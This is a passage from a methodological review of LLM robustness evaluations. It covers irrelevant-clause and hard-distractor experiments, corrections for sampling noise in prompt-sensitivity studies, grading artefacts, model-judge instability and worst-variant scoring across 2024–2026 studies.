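loss from distraction = accuracy with filler − accuracy with the distractor

The best-known experiment on irrelevant clauses lacked this control. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then added a "NoOp" clause, which looked relevant but required no operation. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and the researchers concluded that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

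Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt the NoOp test because the original data wasn't public. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and the researchers picked one that was plausible but didn't affect the answer. For comparison, they wrote filler of the same length that contained the same numbers but suggested no calculation. For Llama 3.3 70B, this filler lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points, and the NoOp clause lowered it by about one and a half to two times as much. Filler without digits had no measurable effect. In these short problems, therefore, added length did little harm, but stray numbers and a misleading suggestion both reduced accuracy.

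Qu and Gomes then looked for where in the model the mistake arises. They took problems that the model solved with filler but not with the NoOp clause, and replaced its internal representation of the NoOp version with that of the filler version, one layer at a time. Swapping at any of the first 22 of the model's 80 layers fully restored its confidence in the right answer, but by layer 36 the swap had almost no effect. Other experiments indicated that between layers 22 and 36 the model selects which operations to perform. The clause apparently leads it to choose a wrong plan, such as one with an unnecessary subtraction, which it then carries out competently. They take this as evidence against the view that models only match patterns.

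Doubling the output of 134 attention heads (components that move information between words) corrected 51% of the failures. But doing the same to a similar number of randomly chosen heads corrected 19%, so some of the failures must have been narrow enough that almost any disturbance could correct them.

Even with a length control, a model that ignored all added text would get a perfect score. *GSM-Symbolic* has a companion set that such a model would fail, because the extra clause there adds a step to the solution.

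### How many misleading passages it takes

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, studied distractors in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained a question, one passage with the answer, and distractors of 100 to 150 tokens each. The "hard" distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had returned for the question. GPT-4o mini removed any that contained the answer, and the researchers shuffled the passages so that position would not favour any kind. These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with 200 questions per condition:

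| Model | 4,000 tokens, filler | 128,000 tokens, filler | 128,000 tokens, random passages | 128,000 tokens, hard passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 87.0% | 82.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.5% | 68.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 93.0% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 77.5% |

Longer context alone lowered Llama's score by 2 points, and replacing the filler with hard passages lowered it by another 25. Qwen2.5 7B also scored lower with longer context. The largest model did as well with random passages as with filler, but lost 14 points when the passages were on the question's topic.

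Gao and colleagues also varied the proportion of hard passages while keeping the length fixed. Llama's accuracy fell from 87.0% with none to 72.5% when they made up a tenth of the distractors, and to 62.0% when they made up all of them. The researchers summarise such curves with a drop ratio:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%) = 14.5 / 25.0 = 0.58

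The first tenth of the hard passages caused more than half of the damage. If every hard passage did equal damage, this share would be 0.1. For Qwen3-Next 80B, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.67 across four sets of questions.

The title's image of one drop of ink overstates how little it takes. A tenth of 128,000 tokens is about 100 hard passages. About ten of them, or 1%, lowered Llama's score by only 1.5 points, which is well within chance. In a prompt of 4,000 tokens, where a tenth means about three passages, its accuracy didn't fall at all. The number of hard passages predicts Llama's accuracy better than their proportion does:

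| Length of prompt | Accuracy with 10% hard passages | Accuracy with about 100 hard passages |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 88.0% | 78.0% |
| 32,000 tokens | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| 64,000 tokens | 77.5% | 76.5% |
| 128,000 tokens | 72.5% | 72.5% |

As the prompt grows, accuracy falls by 15.5 points if hard passages remain 10% of it, but by 5.5 points if the number of hard passages stays constant and only filler is added.

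Gao and colleagues explain the shape of the curve through attention, the calculation by which a model weighs earlier words. The weights must add up to one, so passages compete for them:

attention on the key passage = 1 / (1 + (1 − p) × a + p × b + c)

Here p is the proportion of hard distractors, and c is the pull of the question and instructions. The total pull of the distractors would be a if they were all filler and b if they were all hard. In the attention heads that Llama uses to find information, b was about 340 times a. Raising the proportion of hard distractors from 0 to 10% therefore multiplies the total pull of the distractors by about 35, but raising it from 10% to 100% multiplies it only by about another 10. This accounts for the steep start, though the model still answered most questions correctly after its attention had shifted. When the researchers adjusted the calculation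 to concentrate attention on the strongest passages, accuracy fell.

Gao and colleagues tested whether filtering out some of the hard passages helps. They started with 131,000 tokens and removed either hard or random passages. Down to 47,000 tokens, both methods improved accuracy about equally, and removing hard passages was clearly better only when almost none remained. They attribute most of the gain to the shorter prompt. But random passages also distract, at least in smaller models, so removing them changes more than the length. A further experiment shortened the prompt while keeping the proportion of hard passages constant, but this also cut the number of hard passages by about four-fifths. Replacing the removed passages with filler would be a cleaner test.

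### Documents, old chats and tailored distractors

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, covered a much wider range of tasks. They tested seven models on 11 sets of questions about documents, reasoning, social bias, attitudes to self-preservation and the use of software tools. Each of the 2,766 questions appeared on its own, after random documents, after unrelated chats and after a "hard negative", which is text that resembles the question without helping to answer it. Most distractors were over 12,000 tokens long. These are simple averages over the 11 sets for four of the models:

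| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

The paper's headline figure is a performance drop of up to 80%, for the smallest of these models with hard negatives. That figure is based on the harmonic mean, which weights low scores heavily, so it mostly reflects one set of tool tasks on which the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The model's simple average fell by 45%.

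Most of the scores are pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts (k was eight where the original test didn't specify a number). These scores can hide large effects from distractors. If a distractor cut the chance of success on each attempt from 90% to 60%, the score over eight independent attempts would stay above 99.9%.

The main comparison also has no condition with filler of equal length, so some of the loss may come from the extra 12,000 tokens. A follow-up experiment mixed several kinds of distractor while keeping their total length constant, and the mixtures reduced performance more than any single kind. This shows that content matters, but it is unclear how much of the drop with random documents is due to length.

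The hard negatives that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the reasoning and bias questions may also be unreliable. The model was supposed to reject any that changed or revealed the answer, but the instructions for this check describe a distractor as an "incorrect option", as in a multiple-choice exam. One instruction is to check whether the distractor is the same type of thing as the correct answer, such as a date if the answer is a date. This makes sense for a multiple-choice option, but not for a long document.

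Lee and colleagues write that random text alone damaged the models' resistance to social bias, citing falls from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0% to 33.7% for DeepSeek-R1. But their results table lists the 60.5% and 33.7% scores under hard negatives. With random documents, the models scored 90.0% and 87.0%.

### Perfect scores with 128 irrelevant rules

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) found much smaller effects. They gave models four rules that form a chain ("If X0 then X1" and so on), told them that the first statement in the chain was true and asked whether the last one was. They mixed in up to 128 unrelated rules and used random nonsense names throughout.

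Six of the 16 systems tested, including gpt-oss:20b, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 27B, still answered every question correctly with 128 irrelevant rules in the context. Phi-4-reasoning-plus counts twice because it ran on two set-ups. Three other systems scored 80% with 128 rules, and DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 65% with 64. Each condition had only 20 prompts, so the true accuracy of a system with a perfect score could be as low as 84%.

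The correct answer in this part of the test was always "True", so a model that always answered "True" would get full marks. Another part of the benchmark helps to identify such models by including a rule that contradicts a step in the chain, which makes the expected answer "Indeterminate". Gemma 3 27B failed all 320 of these prompts, so its perfect score with distractors is weak evidence that it picked out the relevant rules. The score for gpt-oss:20b is more convincing because the model answered 72.5% of the contradiction prompts correctly.

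### Why the results differ

The main reason is probably that some distractors are harder than others to tell apart from the material a model needs. In the logic benchmark, the irrelevant rules share no names with the chain, so a model can find the right rules by matching names. Hard passages about the subject of a question contain many of its words, and often the right type of answer. A NoOp clause is about the same objects as the problem and suggests doing something with them. About 1,000 random passages hurt Qwen3-Next 80B's performance no more than filler did, but same-topic passages hurt it more.

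The studies also added different amounts of text, from a single sentence in GSM-IC to as many as about 1,000 passages in Gao and colleagues' study. The older results come from much weaker models. The models in GSM-IC date from 2022, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind the best systems of late 2026, which none of these studies tested. The headline numbers make the differences look even larger than they are, because a macro accuracy of 6%, a harmonic mean that falls by 80% and a perfect score on 20 prompts measure different things.

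### Longer reasoning under distraction

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to identify a passage as irrelevant, but also to reason from it. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on some tests and less accurate on others. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every test shown. Models also wrote more when the distractor was more similar to the question.

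Because the comparison was between answers to the same question, differences in difficulty can't explain the pattern. But the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors. A model that has started with a wrong approach may write more as a result, and cutting its reasoning short might not help. To find out whether extra reasoning causes errors, a tester would have to set the amount of reasoning in advance.

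Comparing models with and without reasoning training is closer to a causal test. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true but irrelevant details to 506 images and had people check that the answers stayed the same. Qwen2.5-VL 7B kept 92.1% of its original accuracy, while five reasoning models built from it kept between 84.4% and 90.3%. These results are for images, and stronger models lost little accuracy, with GPT-5 falling from 81.6% to 78.1%.

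The kind of training also matters. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on examples with distractors. Its average score with hard negatives was 34.4 before training. Training it to imitate model answers lowered the score to 25.2, while rewarding correct final answers raised it to 40.8. Also rewarding the model for quoting the useful part of the text raised the score to 42.9.

### Is it reasonable to treat added information as relevant?

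People usually mention facts for a reason, and school mathematics problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers. A reader who tries to use everything in the problem may therefore be following a sensible convention. On this view, a distractor test penalises models for following it. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems.

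Some test items do give grounds for this complaint. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, Claire is 18 and Jessica is 24, and the irrelevant sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. He would have been 12 then, and 14 when Claire was born. A careful reader might wonder whether the problem contained a mistake, although Jessica's age is still 24.

If the convention were the main cause of the errors, permission to break it should remove most of them. Shi and colleagues added "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt, and accuracy on GSM-IC rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the 22.6 points lost. The convention therefore probably caused some of the errors, though the instruction may have been too mild to show its full effect.

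Taking the most common of 20 sampled answers helped much more, raising accuracy to 88.1%. This improvement is hard to explain if the model assumed the extra sentence mattered, because it would then make the same mistake in most samples. The wrong answers also often fit no sensible reading of the text. For example, a sentence about a neighbour's shampoo gives no reason to answer that a year's supply of soap costs 960 dollars.

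The objection is weaker still for retrieved documents and old chats. Someone who pastes in ten search results expects the reader to work out which ones matter, and few people would treat an earlier conversation on another topic as a clue. The objection is strongest for short, hand-written problems with a suggestive clause, where a wrong answer may show that a model relies too much on the conventions of school exams. That is still a fault in a model that has to work with real documents. A tester can reduce the ambiguity by stating in the prompt that some information may be irrelevant.

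## Separating wording effects from chance and grading errors

A model that samples its replies at random sometimes gives different answers to the same question, and a grader sometimes marks a right answer wrong. Both problems make models look more sensitive to wording than they are.

Chance distorts worst-variant scores more than other scores. The imaginary model with a 95% chance of answering each variant correctly got all ten variants right on only 60% of items, but it would get the same 60% if it were asked each original question ten times.

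To separate chance from wording, a tester can compare one run of each wording with repeated runs of a single wording. Let p_j be the chance of a right answer under wording j, and k the number of wordings. For one item,

loss due to wording = (mean over j of p_j^k) − (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_k)

A tester can separate the effect of wording from chance by comparing two probabilities. The first is the chance of k right answers in a row when one randomly chosen wording is run k times, and the second is the chance when each of k wordings is run once. The first minus the second is zero if the wording has no effect, and it can't be negative. With two wordings at 90% and 60%, average accuracy is 75% and worst-variant accuracy, the chance that both answers are right, is 54%. Running one randomly chosen wording twice would give 58.5%, so wording accounts for only 4.5 of the 21 points lost.

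### Agreement across wordings minus agreement across repeats

Bellibatlu applies the same idea to pairs of verdicts from the model judges in JudgeSense, which has 880 items. Judges mark 250 statements as true or false, rate 250 summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, choose the more relevant of two passages 250 times and choose the better of two chatbot replies 130 times. The measurement takes four steps:

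1. The judge assesses an item under instruction A, then again under exactly the same instruction.
2. It does the same under instruction B, a rewording of A.
3. Self-agreement is the share of identical repeats that get the same verdict. Agreement across wordings is the share of A and B pairs that do.
4. The corrected effect is agreement across wordings minus self-agreement.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated summaries, its ratings matched 99.8% of the time when the same wording was repeated and 79.2% of the time when the wording changed. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives a corrected effect of −20.6 points, so almost none of the disagreement across wordings is due to chance.

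The correction works badly for a judge with a lot of random variation. Suppose a judge tends to say "yes" to an item under instruction A and "no" under B:

| Chance of "yes" under A and B | Self-agreement | Agreement across wordings | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 100% | 0% | −100 points |
| 90% and 10% | 82% | 18% | −64 points |
| 70% and 30% | 58% | 42% | −16 points |

In the last row, rewording still moves the chance of a "yes" by 40 points, but the corrected effect is small because the judge had little self-agreement to lose. In general, if p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities of verdict c under the two instructions, the expected effect on an item is

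corrected effect = −½ × (sum over verdicts of (p(c) − q(c))²)

Bellibatlu therefore doesn't interpret results where self-agreement is below 0.90. The rule followed a pilot in which a wrong decoding setting lowered self-agreement to 0.864. The whole effect disappeared, and nothing in the output revealed the mistake.

Similarly, Haiku looked less sensitive to wording, even though it had become less reliable, when it ran inside agent software that doesn't let the tester set the temperature. On the summaries, its self-agreement fell to 68.4% and its agreement across wordings fell to 56.0%, so the corrected effect shrank from −20.6 to −12.4 points.

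The 0.90 cutoff can bias the measured effects because it selects results by one of the two numbers being subtracted. It excludes 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task. Including them would reduce the average effect on coherence from 18.1 to 15.8 points and raise the effect on relevance from 3.4 to 3.9, but the conclusions would be the same.

### What rewording costs 25 judges

Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks:

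| Task | Judges with self-agreement of at least 0.90 | Average corrected effect | Clearly over 2 points if judges are independent? | Clearly over 2 points if clustered by vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | −18.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | −5.7 points | Yes | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | −4.5 points | Yes | No |
| Relevance | 24 | −3.4 points | Yes | No |

The last two columns differ because the 25 judges come from only eight vendors, one of which supplied seven. Models from the same company share training data and methods, so seven similar results are weaker evidence than seven results from unrelated models. Bellibatlu allows for this by clustering the judges by vendor, which makes the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. All four effects still differ clearly from zero. But on preference and relevance, the claim that rewording costs more than 2 points,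 the smallest effect Bellibatlu considers important in practice, doesn't survive. (The 2-point threshold was itself chosen after the first judge's results were in.)

Showing that the effect differs from zero establishes little, because by the formula above the expected effect is negative whenever two instructions produce even slightly different probabilities. The size of the effect matters more than whether it exists.

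An earlier version of the study used three judges from one company and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. Bellibatlu withdrew that claim after using 25 judges, because the effect on coherence varied by 27 points across judges, while the median judge's effects varied by 14.6 points across the four tasks.

Much of the large effect on coherence comes from its five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its verdict. When Bellibatlu grouped ratings of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the effect fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, still the largest of the four. However, a two-way choice may hide a loss of confidence that a five-point scale would reveal. Size did not predict stability among three Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The study included no OpenAI models.

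### How much disagreement is due to chance

The same correction works for models that answer questions. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to identical and equivalent prompts on a task that requires reasoning about which things are in front of or behind others. The last column of the table below divides the disagreement on identical prompts by the disagreement on equivalent ones.

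| Model | Same answer to identical prompts | Same answer to equivalent prompts | Disagreement that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 85.7% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6% | 72.5% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.1% | 67.1% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 78.0% | 72.1% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 64.8% | 57.3% | 82% |

Equivalent prompts lowered agreement by 6 to 11 points for every model. Without the repeats, Qwen3.5 9B would seem more than three times as sensitive to wording as GPT-4.1, even though most of its disagreement may be random. But only GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 would pass Bellibatlu's 0.90 cutoff, so the subtraction could underestimate the effect of wording on the other four.

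Ignoring repeats can also distort a comparison between judges. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then asked whether the agent had acted safely. Three annotators had to agree that each rewritten policy was equivalent to the original. After a rewrite, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash changed similar shares of their verdicts, 7.9% and 8.7%. On identical repeats, however, GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% and Gemini only 1.1%. Rewriting therefore added 1.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini, which could be chance, and 7.6 points for Gemini.

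GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest judge in that study, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than on a repeat. Wording also made no visible difference in *PRISM* (2026), which uses models to pick out the flaws mentioned in scientific peer reviews. The flaws found with a paraphrased prompt overlapped with the original results slightly more than two runs of the original prompt overlapped with each other.

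Repeating both versions matters more than the number of repeats. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' replies to 500 prompts at temperature zero. Repeating the standard set-up moved the overall score by about a point, but it changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

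Yorke also tried a shorter instruction that asked for the verdict without any reasoning. With this set-up, verdicts differed between repeat runs on only 5.6% of prompts, but they differed from the standard set-up's verdicts on 41.6%. Subtracting the standard set-up's repeat-run rate from 41.6% leaves an excess of 20.5 points, while subtracting the shorter one's leaves 36.0. Yorke subtracts the average of the two rates and reports 28.2. The shorter instruction also dropped other requirements, such as checking for errors, so this excess isn't an effect of wording alone.

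Random variation is a practical problem as well as a measurement problem. If a developer relies on a single GPT-4.1 verdict to decide whether a reply is safe to publish, both chance and the prompt's wording can affect the decision. Repeating the same prompt and taking a majority vote helps with random variation but doesn't correct a consistent preference caused by the wording.

### Paraphrases as a reference for other changes

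Many studies change one detail in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attribute any change in the answer to that detail. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that these studies need a harmless edit for comparison. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9%. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer to nearly as many, 14.1%.

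The harmless edit used for comparison should change about as much of the text as the edit being tested. Asked whether a patient could manage at home, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite would make the swap look harmless. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write paraphrases that altered roughly the same share of tokens as each edit they were testing.

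They used this method to recheck a study that had found two Llama models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, added expressions of uncertainty, or made the language more colourful. They had a larger effect than the matched paraphrase in only 5 of 120 statistical tests, all of them for colourful language and the smaller model.

At temperature 0.7, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model showed more change than repeats of the original prompt did, but 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with the paraphrase. Repeats show how much of a change is due to chance, but not how much any edit of that size would cause. They are the right reference for measuring the effect of rewording itself. The effect of gender or of a distractor should be measured against another edit, as when Qu and Gomes compared a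 misleading clause with filler of the same length.

A detail can affect a model's answers even if changing it flips them about as often as a paraphrase does. Paraphrases may push answers in both directions while a gender swap pushes them all one way. Yang and colleagues found a one-way effect in a different task, in which Qwen3 32B classified short biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. The medical tests also had only 100 patient descriptions, and any paraphrase that changed the medical meaning would have made a real effect harder to detect.

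### Rigid grading and the case that sensitivity is an artefact

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest argument that the literature overstates prompt sensitivity. It tested seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each answered questions from six benchmarks under 12 templates, with greedy decoding. GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original instructions, and the templates also varied the option labels and the requested answer format.

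The researchers then scored the models in two ways. They first used rigid methods suited to each benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the options without letting the model write a reply. For questions about stories, they counted the words the reply shared with the correct answer. They also used a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, giving it the question, the correct answer and the model's full reply to check whether the reply matched.

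For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, rigid scoring gave accuracies from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points and mean accuracy was 90.3%. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which must be an error, because 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.)

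The templates also agreed more about which models were best. This table shows the average correlation between the rankings from two templates:

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Model judge, same models | Model judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | Not tested |
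| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | Not tested | Not tested | 0.81 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison with rigid scoring. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation rises only to 0.50 for the four open models, so their ranking still depends considerably on the template. The correlation of 0.90 for all seven models is probably due largely to the wider differences in ability between the open and commercial models.

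Rigid scoring probably caused trouble partly because the scoring method did not match the prompt. One template tells the model to begin its answer with "I have chosen option". A model that follows this instruction will give most of its probability to "I" at the start of its answer, and its probabilities for "A" or "B" at that point may not reliably predict which option it would choose. Sclar and colleagues also compared the probabilities of valid options, so some of their 76-point spread may have a similar cause.

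Older models showed the same pattern. For Llama 2 7B, grading with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that the variation in older models also came from grading, rather than from a weakness that newer models have overcome.

A model judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a grading rule that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as steady as the judge's. This is weak evidence about wording, however, because the MATH templates barely differed. Some only replaced "Problem" with "Task" or changed the worked examples.

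### The same replies with different scores

Karmakar and Chatterjee found a grading error of this kind in their own study. In one of their templates for ARC-Challenge, they told the model to think step by step and give the letter of its answer on the last line. Their grader marked a reply correct only if the reply or its last line began with the correct letter. Five models that averaged 79.6% under the other templates scored 14.2% under this one, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

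The researchers then searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is B", and the average rose to 75.5%. When they instead added "Final answer:" to each reply and had the model complete it with a single letter, the average was 80.8%. The grader had caused nearly all of the apparent 65-point drop. The second method also helped with replies that had been cut off at the length limit. Qwen2.5 7B, which sometimes repeated itself until it reached that limit, scored 71.0% with the text search and 89.6% with the second method.

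In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a misleading hint seemed to cut the number of correct replies from 154 out of 400 to zero. Every reply marked wrong contained the right answer followed by a source label, which the prompt had asked for but the grader treated as part of the answer. Without the label, all 800 replies, with and without the hint, were correct. The hint had changed how often the model added the label, but not its answers.

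### Steady averages and unstable questions

Hua and colleagues had people check some of the results, and this check limits what they can conclude. For each benchmark, three annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, and the majority decided each mark. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. On the other 27%, they were correct under some templates and incorrect under others.

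The share of questions with the same result under every template ranged from 88% on SimpleQA to 52% on GPQA Diamond. This share includes questions that the model always got wrong, which may explain much of the high figure for SimpleQA.

On ARC-Challenge, 14% of Gemma 2's questions had mixed results, even though its overall accuracy hardly changed. This is possible because gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. If 14% of the questions in a 1,000-question test were right or wrong at random, the total score would have a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, close to the 0.5 that Hua and colleagues measured. If Gemma 2's average on the 50 checked questions was also about 90%, its worst-variant accuracy was between 77% and 86%.

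Some of the 27% may be due to grading errors or chance. If annotators got 1% of the verdicts wrong at random, about 11% of otherwise stable questions would have at least one wrong verdict among 12. Grading errors matter most for NarrativeQA, where agreement between annotators had a kappa of only 0.69. On GPQA Diamond, kappa was 0.91, so grading errors are less likely to explain why almost half of the questions had mixed results. Hua and colleagues didn't repeat identical prompts, so the part due to chance is unknown.

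The conclusion that sensitivity is largely an artefact is convincing for large swings in total scores under rigid grading, but it doesn't extend to individual answers. The templates behind that conclusion also changed only the instructions around a question, never the question itself. Faghih and colleagues reworded questions and found many item-level changes, even though their graders accepted equivalent answers.

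### Unreadable replies

Whether a reply in the wrong format counts as a failure depends on whether a person or a program reads it. "I'd go with B" is a good answer for a person, but it may be as useless as a wrong answer to a program that expects a single letter. Hua and colleagues told their judge to consider only the option finally chosen, so it did not penalize replies that ignored a format the template had asked for. Their scores therefore describe how the models would do with human readers. A developer whose software depends on a fixed format also needs a score that counts format errors as failures.

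Format failures are usually easier to fix than wrong answers. A developer can restrict the model's output to valid letters, as Karmakar and Chatterjee did, or improve the program that reads the replies, but neither change corrects a wrong answer.

Whether the tester or the model is at fault also depends on what the prompt asked for. The source label was entirely the tester's mistake, because the model lost marks for following its instructions. A model that writes a paragraph when told to give one letter has failed to follow an instruction, even if the paragraph contains the right answer.

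Rewording a prompt can itself make replies unreadable. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to state their confidence as a number after answering. Under one template, only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's replies on the film-review test SST-2 contained a readable number. Under three other templates, the share across all five tests ranged from 29% to 100%. The wording changed the model's behaviour here, and a more tolerant grader couldn't have recovered the missing numbers because the model hadn't given any.

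How a study counts such replies can largely determine its result. Weng and colleagues found an excess flip rate of 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash when they excluded its unreadable verdicts, and 26.6% when they counted each one as a changed verdict. Bellibatlu counts unreadable verdicts as disagreements but leaves out refusals, since a judge that refuses hasn't given conflicting verdicts. Leaving out refusals also matters, because Claude Sonnet refused about a quarter of the relevance items, which came from a collection of medical papers. If a study reports both the share of readable replies and the accuracy of their content, readers can apply whichever standard fits their use.

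### When the judge is sensitive to wording

A model judge avoids many of the mistakes of a rigid rule, but it may introduce its own. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) distinguishes changes in results caused by rewording the tested model's prompt, which are evidence about that model, from changes caused by rewording the judge's instructions, which are evidence about the judge.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured the second effect with five judges and five wordings of each instruction. Averaged over the tasks in its main table, agreement (kappa) was 0.40 across wordings (the text gives 0.24) and 0.89 across repeats of one instruction at a temperature close to zero. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80. But when one instruction was repeated at temperature 0.7, the judges' kappa was only 0.39, so random sampling alone could produce as much disagreement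 as rewording.

Repeating each wording many times reduces this problem. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges assess ten questions 20 times under each of two equivalent instructions. The most common verdict differed between the instructions for 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. Chance can still affect this comparison, because if a judge picks each of two replies about equally often, its most common verdict can easily change from one set of 20 runs to the next.

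The judge in Hua and colleagues' study had an easier task than most of these, since it only had to compare a reply with a known answer. Its agreement with the human majority had a kappa of at least 0.98 on the three multiple-choice tests, but 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where it had to decide whether two phrases meant the same thing. Rigid grading rules also work worst on this kind of question.

Hua and colleagues also regraded the ARC-Challenge replies with GPT-4o mini. Mean accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been judging its own replies. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 2.0 points when it judged itself and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini was the judge, so most of its apparent sensitivity depended on the choice of judge.

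A judge that is too strict or too lenient by the same amount under every template will misstate accuracy but won't create a false spread between templates. A false spread appears when a new template changes the style of the replies and the style affects the judge's verdicts. A tester can check for this by saving the replies to any item whose result changed, then grading each one again, both with the same judging instruction and with a reworded one. If the verdict on the same reply changes, the judge is unstable.

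## Whether the worst variant should count for more than the average

The argument for putting the worst variant first has four steps:

1. Users don't know which wording of their question will work.
2. Nobody can pick out the failing wording in advance.
3. A right answer to some other wording doesn't repair the wrong answer that a user received.
4. Anyone who calls a model reliable must therefore show how it does on the worst wording.

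Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, supplied most of the evidence for the first two steps. Earlier studies had mainly varied a single instruction used for a whole test. A developer who has a test with known answers can try several instructions and keep the best, but a person with a single question has no such test. Cao and colleagues also think it unrealistic to expect ordinary users to become good at writing prompts.

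### RobustAlpacaEval

The RobustAlpacaEval test starts from a small set of varied user requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them for meaning and fluency. The wordings differ a good deal: the number of single-word edits needed to turn one into another is about 72% of their average length in words.

Many of the requests have no single right answer, so the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo as a yardstick. It compared each reply with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's reply was better. A score of 50 means that the two models are equally good. For each request, Cao and colleagues took the lowest and highest scores over the eleven wordings (the original and ten paraphrases), then averaged these over all requests. Their worst score is therefore worst-variant accuracy with marks between 0 and 100 in place of right and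 wrong. These are the results for five of the seven models:

| Model | Original wording | Average of 11 | Worst of 11 | Best of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.6 | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.5 | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |

Llama 2 70B did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo when scored on the wordings it handled best, but it nearly always lost when scored on those it handled worst. The 45.5-point gap between the two scores is the study's best-known result.

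Ranking by worst score also changes the order of some models. Llama 2 13B beats ChatGPT by 4 points on average but trails it by 0.6 in the worst case. But the worst scores of all seven models lie between 4 and 10, so a ranking based on them depends on small differences.

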